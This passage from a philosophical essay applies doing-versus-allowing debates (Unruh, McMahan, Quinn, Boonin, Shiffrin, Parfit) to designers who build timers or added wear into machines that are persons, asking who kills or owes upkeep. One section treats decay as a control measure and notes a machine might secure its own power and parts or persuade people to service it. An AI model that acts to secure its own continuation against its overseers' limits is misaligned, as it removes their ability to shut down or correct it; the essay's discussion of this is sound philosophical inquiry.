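Hanna had considered and rejected this explanation, using the example of a man who will become violent in his sleep unless he buys an expensive drug. The man ought to buy it, even though he has not yet wronged anyone and could prevent more harm by giving the money away. Unruh replies that people also have obligations to those they can foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if donating the fare could save a life.

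Innocent mistakes are harder for Unruh to explain. If someone else had labelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, the woman who used it would be blameless, but Unruh thinks she should still rush back to the teapot before saving strangers. Unruh suggests she should take responsibility, as a careful lorry driver might after running over a child. That seems right about how she should behave, but it's less clear that she wronged anyone by trusting a label. A designer who discovered on day 310 that a supplier's chip contained an unsuspected timer would probably feel obliged to fix it too, and Unruh's explanation would be equally strained.

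The duty also has to be very strong. Unruh imagines a woman who isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea, while five strangers have definitely swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the woman may go back to the tea and leave the strangers to die, even if she is only 75 percent sure it was arsenic. If one person is drinking the tea, she would be giving up five lives for a three-in-four chance of saving one. Unruh admits it is hard to justify giving one's own actions so much weight.

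### Finishing a killing by letting someone die

McMahan once held that a person who withdraws aid lets the victim die only if he did not cause the victim's need for it. McMahan later dropped this condition. Suppose a man infects a woman with a deadly disease, keeps her alive by connecting her to his own body, and then disconnects himself. As Persson and Savulescu describe McMahan's later view, the man lets her die by disconnecting himself, but he also lets his earlier act of infecting her become a killing.

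On this view, a designer who refuses to send the code on day 349 lets the machine die, and that refusal makes installing the timer an act of killing. The designer could not excuse their conduct as a whole by pointing out that the last step was only a refusal to help.

If someone else had been keeping the infected woman alive, and the man who infected her removed that aid, McMahan would have to say that the man killed her twice, once by infecting her and once by removing the aid. Persson and Savulescu object to counting two killings. But we could say that he killed her once by doing two things, as we would of a man who poisoned his uncle and then locked out the ambulance crew.

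They also point out that causing something fatal doesn't always count as killing. If a snake's bite kills someone within minutes, people say that the snake killed him. If someone lights a bushfire that reaches a victim several days later, they are less inclined to say that the person who lit it killed him. Delay can't be the whole explanation, because someone who gives a slow poison still kills even if it takes a year. A bushfire's path also depends on the wind and on where people happen to be. A designer might hope that a 350-day timer would make people similarly reluctant to call the result killing, but the timer does exactly what the designer set it to do.

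Persson and Savulescu use another case, Allergy, to argue that killing isn't always harder to justify than letting die. Doctors start a machine that supplies a dying patient with a drug, knowing there is a small risk of a fatal allergic reaction. He has the reaction. If they leave the machine on, the allergy will kill him, and they will have killed him by starting the machine. If they remove it, he will die of his original disease, with no more conscious life than if they had left it on.

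It seems permissible to do either. If leaving the machine on would be even slightly better for the patient, and he wanted it, Persson and Savulescu think the doctors should leave it on. The doctors would then have killed him for a tiny benefit. Persson and Savulescu add that if someone had to give each dose by hand, it would be hard to deny that the doctors could give the last, fatal one, which would be very like a lethal injection.

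A defender of the distinction can answer that the patient wants this, loses almost nothing by it, and can waive his right not to be killed. On Unruh's account, the doctors also have no wrong to put right, because they took a reasonable risk for the patient's benefit. A firm that installed a timer to sell replacement machines could not give either answer unless the machine wanted to die.

### Harm that takes years to arrive

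Unruh argues that these cases matter, though they may look contrived, because they are simple examples of a common situation in which someone starts a long chain of causes and later has a chance to stop it. Someone who pushes a boulder onto a man below hardly has time to intervene. But a government that pays for coal-fired power stations may have 50 years to prevent some of the resulting harm, and if it doesn't, it lets itself do harm.

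The ministers will have changed by then, but Unruh thinks a government or a company can remain the same agent. Her example is a city council that buys cheap, faulty railway switches and years later fails to replace them. The council lets itself do harm, while a pressure group that could have made it replace them merely allows harm. Similarly, a firm that installed a timer would still be responsible for it after its engineers had left. A keeper who bought the machine on day 100 and could have asked for the code but didn't bother would be more like the pressure group.

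A long chain also gives people time to intervene again before anyone dies. In Hanna's case Two Buttons, a woman did something last week that is about to kill five people. She presses a button that will save them but kill someone else, and can then press a second button that cancels the first. Hanna thinks deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best result, would require her to press the second button. It would be odd to forbid her to start the process that kills the one but permit her to let it continue. Unruh is less certain, because the five are now safe and pressing the second button would endanger them again.

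The same problem could arise if a firm sent a reset code to five machines whose timers were running out, and then learned that the signal would burn out a sixth. The firm is responsible for the danger to all six, so telling it to put right its own wrongs doesn't settle whether it should cancel the signal.

Unruh adds a third button, which the woman could press beforehand to make the second one useless. A designer could similarly seal the timer so that nobody could ever reset it. If people ought to undo the harm they have set in motion, they presumably shouldn't destroy their own ability to undo it. The designer of a sealed timer could truthfully say on day 349 that nothing could be done, but would be to blame for that too. Oxitec's position is closer to this designer's than to the poisoner's, because once its males have mated, it could hardly find and treat every flower vase where their offspring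 hatch.

### A timer that suits its designer

Quinn thought a person can kill by letting an object do what they want it to do. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, you are on a train, on your way to save some people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because it is taking you where you want to go. Quinn says you kill the person on the track, because the train is acting as your agent. You would only let the person die if you had some other reason for not stopping the train, such as treating an injured passenger, and would not have minded if somebody else had stopped it.

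Two designers could differ in the same way. The first wants its timer to run out so that customers will buy new machines, and it threatens to sue a hobbyist who has worked out the code. The second installed its timer for safety and now knows the machine is harmless, but its only qualified engineer is busy with a dangerous fault elsewhere. It would be glad if the hobbyist succeeded. By Quinn's account, the first designer kills the machine by leaving the timer running, while the second, at this stage, only lets it die.

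Oxitec resembles the first designer, since it wants the gene to kill mosquitoes and would object if someone put tetracycline in the breeding sites.

Despite the difference in attitude, on McMahan's view the second designer will still have killed the machine if it fails, because that designer installed the timer, though perhaps with a good excuse. Quinn's idea makes more difference for a keeper who had no part in the design. If he buys the machine, learns about the timer and leaves it running because he wants the rack, he would also kill the machine, even though he didn't install the timer.

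This comes close to proving too much. Webb left the spare part on the shelf because wear was about to free his rack, and he would have been annoyed if someone else had fitted the part. If wear could act for him as the train acts for its passenger, Webb killed his machine. Jones would also have killed his cousin, since he had come to drown him and was glad to let him drown, so both cases in Rachels's famous comparison would be killings.

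Quinn could limit the idea to devices that someone is using, and exclude natural processes that happen to suit that person. A timer is plainly a device. Wear is harder to classify, because one designer may pick a short-lived component for the same reason another installs a timer. For a keeper such as Webb, who had no say in that choice, wear is more like the bathwater.

Custom may matter here too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard thinks that how the distinction applies to designers and users of machines depends partly on norms people have yet to establish. For example, if firms were expected to publish their codes when they stopped supporting a product, keeping a code secret would look less like declining to help and more like obstructing a rescue.

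### Parts for one machine or for five

Suppose a designer has enough parts to save either one machine it made or five made by other firms. All six are persons and will fail tomorrow. The designer's machine is failing because the designer chose a short-lived component, while the other five were damaged in a flood. The designer sold its machine years ago to a keeper who took over its care, so the designer no longer has a parent's reason to put that machine first.

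A repair shop with the same parts should save the five. But if choosing the component was like poisoning the tea, the designer should save its own machine and let the five fail. If lightning had damaged that machine instead, the designer would have no such reason to prefer it and should save the five.

The comparison with poison is closest if the designer added the fatal need later. Suppose the machine had been running well for 100 days when the designer sent it an update containing the timer. The machine already existed and could have kept running without the timer, just as the tea drinker was well before the woman poisoned his tea. Because the update put the machine in danger, the designer would owe it the code before owing anything to the other five.

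A timer or short-lived component that was there from the start is different because the machine never existed without it, just as no larva that inherits Oxitec's gene ever existed without the gene. Unlike the poisoner, who endangered a life her victim already had, the designer took no earlier, safer life from the machine. Unruh's explanation for putting one's own victim first requires a past or foreseeable wrong, and it isn't obvious that the designer committed one.

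Unruh's climate examples also involve victims who don't exist when the harm begins, and she assumes that people can harm future generations, which she calls plausible but controversial. But a child born into a hotter world could have been the same child in a cooler one, if the same parents had still conceived it, whereas a machine whose memory was made of a different material might have been a different machine. Unless creating a being with a fatal need can wrong it, the first test gives the designer no reason to save its own machine before the other five.

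## Building a mind that must wear out

Whether a maker can wrong a being by creating it with a fatal need may depend on whether the maker could have left the need out. Suppose two engineers, Marsh and Lund, each design a machine that loses 1.0 points a day. All the wear in Marsh's machine comes from its analog hardware, and nobody knows how to reduce it. Lund's better hardware loses only 0.8 points a day, but he deliberately adds another 0.2.

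On mains power, either machine can restore 0.8 points a day by itself, so Lund's machine would have kept up with its own wear if he had added nothing.

| What the keeper supplies | Marsh's machine fails | Lund's machine fails | Lund's machine would fail without the added wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 40 | Day 40 | Day 50 |
| Mains power only | Day 200 | Day 200 | No fixed end |
| Mains power and servicing | No fixed end | No fixed end | No fixed end |

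A keeper who owned both machines could not tell them apart by how long they lasted. But with Lund's addition, an abandoned machine stops ten days sooner, and a machine with only mains power stops at day 200 instead of continuing. A regularly serviced machine loses no time, though it now depends on someone to keep supplying the parts.

### Reasons for limiting a machine's life

One reason to build machines that wear out is to save energy. Ororbia and Friston cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early large language model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Digital computers use far more, partly because they keep moving data to and from memory.

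That is a reason to compute inside the memory and accept the hardware's faults, including its wear. It supports Marsh's design if the efficient materials are the ones that wear out. It doesn't support Lund's addition, because his machine would compute the same way without it. The extra wear also means someone has to manufacture more replacement parts, which takes energy.

Ororbia and Friston also think that intelligence develops from the need to survive. They connect intelligent behaviour with "persistence in the face of an environment that could bring about its end". Animals and people learn many different tasks, and they die if something goes badly wrong. Drawing on existentialist philosophers, Ororbia and Friston add that a finite life gives people a reason to teach, make art and have children, though they acknowledge that these philosophers were writing about human beings.

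Their argument needs only an environment that *could* end the machine. Without the added wear, Lund's machine would still have to avoid overheating, being crushed and losing its power supply. It could learn nothing from an end that came on the same day whatever it did, since learning requires some actions to turn out better than others. It could learn something from the added wear if it could get itself serviced, for example by persuading people to do it, but a designer might not want it to become very good at that.

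Knowing that it will certainly end might still lead a machine to train a successor while it has time, as people write wills. But a machine that merely might fail next week has an equally good reason to start training one now.

Researchers in artificial life, who imitate living processes in software, robots and chemistry, sometimes want their creations to die so that new kinds can develop. In *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, Gershenson (2018) reports that digital evolution commonly stops when organisms can maintain themselves indefinitely, and that experimenters have used death to introduce novelty. This gives them a reason to remove some members of a population, but they could do that by deleting programs at random, without building decay into each one. They could also save a copy first, which nobody could do for a mortal machine. Their reason also doesn't apply to Lund,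 who is building only one machine.

Control comes closest to being a reason for decay itself. Unlike an off switch, which someone has to use, decay stops a machine unless someone intervenes. Lund might worry that his machine will keep running after everyone who understands it has gone. But if keepers can cut off its electricity, the machine fails on day 50 without the added wear and on day 40 with it, so Lund gains only ten days. The added wear makes a large difference only if the machine has secured its own electricity and nobody will service it. A machine that can secure its own electricity might also obtain spare parts.

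Lund might also want to sell servicing, or a new machine every 200 days. That does require decay, but he could hardly justify it to the machine on those grounds.

### Responsible for existence or for neediness

In the debate about abortion, philosophers have discussed a similar distinction between creating someone who has a need and giving a need to someone who already exists. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a woman who is kidnapped by admirers of an unconscious violinist and wakes up with his bloodstream connected to her kidneys. He will die if she disconnects herself before he recovers. Thomson argued that the woman may disconnect herself, and that a pregnant woman may likewise refuse to let a foetus use her body, even if the foetus is a person. Some critics replied that the kidnapped woman did nothing to make the violinist ill, whereas a woman who chose to have sex is partly responsible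 for the foetus's need.

Harry Silverstein answered these critics with a case that McMahan calls Imperfect Drug in *The Ethics of Killing*. Ten years ago, a doctor found an unconscious cellist who was about to die. The only treatment was a drug that would cure him but damage his kidneys ten years later. The doctor gave it to him, knowing that when his kidneys failed, only she would have the right tissue type to keep him alive. They have now failed, and he needs the use of hers.

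It seems clear that saving the cellist's life did not commit the doctor to saving it again. Silverstein argues that this is because she is responsible for his being alive now, but not for his needing her help. She would be responsible for his need only if she could have kept him alive without his needing her.

David Boonin used a version of this case in *A Defense of Abortion* (2002). He says the doctor is responsible for the patient's existence but not for his neediness, given that he exists. Heathwood's *Handout on the Responsibility Objection* (2020), which covers Boonin's later work, turns the distinction into two principles. Suppose that, as a foreseeable result of your choice, someone will die without your help. Boonin accepts that this person has a right to your help if, without your choice, the person would have existed and been fine. He denies that your choice gives the person this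 right if the person would not otherwise have existed.

Marsh is like the doctor because she could not have built her machine without it being subject to wear, just as the doctor could not have saved the cellist without damaging his kidneys. Lund is more like a doctor who has a harmless version of the drug but mixes in something that will ruin the patient's kidneys. On Boonin's view, then, Lund's machine has a right to his help, but Marsh's machine has no right to hers, at least on this ground.

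Even Lund is responsible for only part of what his machine needs. It needs mains power because of the 0.8 points of wear he could not avoid, and it needs servicing because of the 0.2 he added. By this reasoning, he owes it servicing but not mains power.

Lund might object that he did only one thing, building a machine that was bound to wear out, and that without that act there would be no machine. The doctor who adulterated the drug could also say that she gave the patient only one tablet. Silverstein's test avoids this problem because it depends on whether the maker could have produced the same being without the need, regardless of how many acts that would have taken.

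Lund might also say that he would never have built the machine without a limit on its life, but he could have. If the law allowed only machines that wore out, he would be closer to the doctor with a single imperfect drug, and legislators would be responsible for the limit.

McMahan agrees that the doctor in Imperfect Drug has no special reason to help the cellist, but he rejects Silverstein's explanation. He describes a man who carries a defective gene and knows that any child he conceives will have a short life full of agony. If the man has a child anyway, he is responsible for its agony, even though the child could not have existed without that agony. He could have prevented it by not having the child. Likewise, Marsh could have prevented her machine's need for servicing by not building the machine.

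If McMahan is right, something else must explain why the doctor owes the cellist nothing more. One possibility is that she found him dying and gave him ten more years. Marsh can't say anything like that. She is more like a parent than a doctor in this respect, because nobody was in danger before she built her machine.

Responsibility of this kind does not imply blame. McMahan compares it to the responsibility of a driver whose steering column unavoidably breaks, causing the car to hit a parked vehicle. The driver has done nothing wrong but still has to compensate the vehicle's owner. Marsh might owe her machine some servicing in the same way, even though building it was acceptable.

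### What parents owe for needs they could not prevent

Parents cannot have a newborn that feeds itself. On Silverstein's and Boonin's view, they are responsible for the baby's existence but not for its hunger, so it is hard to see why they must feed it. Most people believe parents have this duty, and may conclude that the distinction between existence and neediness is mistaken.

Boonin replies that creating a child may not by itself create a duty to support it. He doubts that a man violates anyone's moral rights by refusing to pay for a child he took every precaution to avoid and told his partner he did not want. The state may still properly require him to pay. This makes sense if child support is partly a way of sharing a cost that somebody has to bear, but anyone who thinks the father owes the money to his child will find this view too lenient.

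Boonin also argues that even a parent's duties have limits. No court would make a father undergo a series of painful bone marrow transplants for his child, and Boonin thinks pregnancy imposes a burden of that kind. Greasley's *Review of David Boonin, Beyond Roe* (2021) describes the real case behind this argument. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a blood disease, asked an American court to make his cousin, David Shimp, donate bone marrow, but the judge refused.

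This second reply helps neither engineer much, because servicing a machine takes parts and money, which is much closer to paying child support than to donating bone marrow. Boonin's first reply is more useful to Marsh. If the duty of upkeep comes from taking on a machine's care, as the case of the ten-dollar robot suggested, Marsh has that duty while she keeps her machine and can pass the duty to a willing buyer.

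In *Parental Obligation*, Wieland instead bases parents' duties on their unique position to help or harm their children. She accepts that this can be unfair to parents, though she does not think it unjust. If Marsh were the only person with the drawings for her machine's parts, she would be in a similar position whether or not she was to blame for its wear. Wieland's reasoning would give Marsh a duty to help, perhaps by publishing the drawings, after which she would no longer be the only one able to help.

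Someone who does not owe a machine support may still not be free to destroy it. In another version of the bone marrow case, a machine is already drawing marrow from Shimp, and a doctor can free him only by painlessly killing McFall. Boonin thinks the doctor may do it, because McFall has no right to the support and would be dead without it. Greasley doubts this. She says she may have no duty to give her savings to stop someone dying of exposure, but that does not seem to permit her to kill him to stop him taking the money by force. Likewise, Marsh could not justify crushing her machine just by showing that she did not owe it a spare part.

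### If the alternative was a different machine

So far the comparison has depended on the assumption that Lund could have built the same machine without the added wear. The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed how much can depend on this kind of assumption, and called the difficulty the non-identity problem.

*The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* describes Boonin's example of the problem. Wilma could take a pill and conceive later, but she finds this inconvenient and conceives at once. Her daughter Pebbles has a serious and irreversible disability. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a different child, Rocks, without the disability. Most people feel that Wilma did something wrong. But if Pebbles's life is worth living, it is hard to say that Wilma made her worse off, because Pebbles would not have existed if Wilma had waited. Rocks never existed, so he cannot be worse off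 either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the problem depends on an intuition that seems obvious at first, that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Someone who keeps this intuition has to say that Wilma did nothing wrong. Boonin accepts this, provided that the child's life is worth living and the choice does not burden anyone else. Lund might not meet the second condition, because the wear he added leaves every later keeper with a servicing bill.

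Parfit preferred to change the intuition, and in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017) he argued for principles on which coming into existence can benefit someone. Wilma could have given Rocks a greater benefit than she gave Pebbles, so we can criticise her choice even though she made nobody worse off. If a longer-lived machine would have gained more from existing, we can criticise Lund in the same way.

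However, this criticism would not give Lund's machine a personal claim on him. Parfit compares the benefits to two different beings, and the one that exists has received a benefit. Unlike the poisoner, Lund would have no past injury to put right.

### Paint on the same chip

Whether Lund's machine has grounds for complaint may therefore depend on how he made it wear faster. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* describes the view that a person's identity comes from their genome, which comes from a particular egg and sperm. A machine has neither, but the closest equivalent may be the blank chip on which it learns. This is a natural choice for a mortal computer, because what it learns works only on that chip.

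Suppose Lund paints a corrosive coating onto a finished chip. Without the coating, the same machine would have had the same chip and needed no servicing, so he has made that machine worse off. Now suppose he instead orders a chip made of a less durable material. A better material would have meant a different chip, so no machine with this chip would have lasted longer. If a machine can complain only about being made worse off, it can complain about the coating but not the material, even if it lasts as long either way and Lund's motives are the same. It seems odd that he could avoid the complaint by choosing a weaker material instead of damaging a finished chip.

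Denying that the unpainted machine would have been the same individual is not a convincing way to get the same answer in both cases. Its weights would have adjusted to a chip without the coating, so they would have been different after a hundred days of learning. But a child who goes to a different school also learns different things and is still the same child. If every difference in learning produced a different individual, even something as minor as leaving a window open could make Lund's machine a different one.

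One could also use a looser idea of identity. Wilma's doctor might tell her that "her child" would be healthier if she waited, meaning whichever child she had. A laboratory that had ordered one machine might likewise say that "its machine" would have lasted longer if Lund had used the better chip. This is a good way to describe the laboratory's interests, but it does less to show that Lund harmed the machine he actually built, whose parts would still be unassembled if he had used the better chip.

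The non-identity problem is less troubling once the machine exists. If Lund can wash off the coating on day 100, this machine will be worse off if he refuses. Pebbles's disability is irreversible, so nobody has a similar chance to help her. Lund can't replace the whole memory material without destroying what the machine has learned, but somebody can still make up the extra 0.2 points a day with servicing. The non-identity problem might excuse him for building the machine as he did, but later refusals to help can still leave it worse off.

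### A gift that also injures

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers a reason to think that a being can have a complaint against its maker even if it could not have existed in better condition. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who drops cubes of gold from a plane to people he cannot consult. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be glad on balance, because the gold is worth far more to him than an unbroken arm. But Shiffrin thinks the donor has still wronged him and owes him something for the injury.

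Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescue. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm without asking him if that is the only way to save him from something worse, but not just to make him richer. Creating someone is like dropping the gold, since nobody is in danger before they exist. Parents therefore impose harms such as pain and eventual death on someone who could not agree to them, for the sake of benefits that person did not need. Shiffrin does not conclude that people should stop having children, but she denies that having them is morally innocent and thinks parents may owe their children something for the burdens of life.

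This would help to explain Imperfect Drug. The doctor could accept the damage to her patient's kidneys because she was saving him from death. Marsh was not rescuing anyone, so if Shiffrin is right, Marsh's machine may have a claim against her for its wear, even though she had no better material and its life is well worth having. Lund is in a worse position, like a donor who could have lowered the gold gently but chose to throw it.

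People who believe that ordinary parents owe their children no compensation for making them mortal will find this too demanding. They can still accept a weaker version, which applies only when a maker imposes more harm than the gift required. It would cover Lund's paint, but it would cover his choice of the poorer chip only if "the gift" means giving existence to some machine or other, so the non-identity problem comes back.

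### Whether parents kill their children by having them

Showing that Lund started the events that led to his machine's end isn't enough to show that he killed it. Parents who conceive a child also start events that lead to its death, and they know it will eventually die, but nobody believes that they kill the child by conceiving it.

It seems unimportant that Lund can calculate the day the machine will fail, while parents do not know when their children will die. Suppose a couple know that any child of theirs will inherit a disease that causes death at about thirty. They may be wrong to have a child, but when she dies of the disease, they have not killed her. Marsh can also calculate when her machine will fail without servicing, since it wears at the same rate as Lund's.

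It also does not depend entirely on what the maker wants. Lund may want his machine to fail, while parents usually want their children to live. But Marsh may also be pleased that her machine wears out, because she sells replacements, and her pleasure does not change what she did to it.

A better explanation is that parents do not introduce death into a life that would otherwise have been free of it. They cannot produce an immortal child, just as Marsh cannot produce a machine that never wears out. Suppose a couple pay a doctor to alter their embryo so that the person it becomes will die at thirty instead of eighty. They seem much more like people who give a slow poison than like ordinary parents. Lund does the same sort of thing when he paints the chip.

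If Lund's painted machine receives mains power but no servicing, it fails on day 200. It would have kept going without the paint. It is reasonable to say that Lund killed it, while a keeper who could have serviced it let it die. Marsh did not kill her machine, although it would fail on the same day for lack of the same servicing.

It is less clear that the designer kills the machine if nobody supplies power either. The machine then fails on day 40 after losing 40 points, only 8 of them because of the paint. Without the paint, it would have failed on day 50. One could still call this killing, because anyone who kills a mortal being only brings its death forward. But the neglect does most of the damage, so mentioning only the designer would be misleading.

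If the keeper provides both power and servicing, the wear Lund added doesn't end the machine. Whether Lund has killed it therefore depends partly on what other people do after he sells it.

### Designer, buyer and later keeper

Suppose a buyer takes Lund's machine on day 0 and supplies mains power but no servicing. He sells it on day 100, when it is at 80 points. The second buyer also powers it without servicing it, and it fails on day 200. Each had the machine for 100 days and let it lose 20 points.

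The buyer and the later keeper need not be equally responsible for the machine's end, because servicing would have saved it at any time before day 200. When the buyer handed it over, it still had 100 days left with power alone, and any keeper willing to pay for servicing could have kept it at 80 points. The later keeper neglected it until nobody could save it. If the buyer had sold it on day 199 without mentioning its condition, he would have borne far more of the responsibility.

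So many people help cause the machine's existence or its failure that having done so can't settle who owes it anything. *How Do We Acquire Parental Responsibilities?* raises this problem about a man called Gaston, whose partner conceives. The child's potential grandparents, the maker of an imperfect contraceptive and an obstetrician might also have helped cause the child's existence, so being a cause doesn't explain why Gaston in particular should support it. Investors, a chip factory and a delivery driver likewise contributed to Lund's machine. Lund has a special responsibility because he chose the extra wear, and the buyer has one because he took on the machine's care.

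If Lund disclosed the added wear to the buyer and lowered the price, the buyer could not fairly bill him for servicing later. But the machine was not a party to the sale, so their agreement does not cancel any claim it has against Lund. If the buyer asked for a short-lived model to save money, the machine may also have a complaint against him, because he helped choose its wear.

The table assumes that Lund painted the chip, so that his machine could have existed without the extra wear.

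| Where the wear came from | What the designer owes | What the buyer owes | What a later keeper owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh could not avoid it | The truth about the wear, and any drawings that only she has | Upkeep until someone else takes over | Upkeep from the day he takes over |
| Lund added it and told the buyer | Removal of the paint, or help with servicing | Upkeep, without a refund from Lund | Upkeep, and a warning to the next keeper |
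| Lund added it and hid it | Removal of the paint, or the whole cost of servicing | Upkeep, which he can charge to Lund | Upkeep, which he can charge to Lund |

These duties are not shares of a fixed total, so one person's duty does not shrink because another also behaved badly. If two people each ignore a drowning child, neither can claim to be only half to blame. The later keeper did not choose the paint, but he would still have left the machine without a part he had agreed to provide.

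Suppose he learns about the paint on day 190, when his machine is at 62 points and has ten days left. Lund denies that he owes anything, and a court will take a year to decide. The keeper ought to start servicing the machine at once and argue about the bill afterwards.
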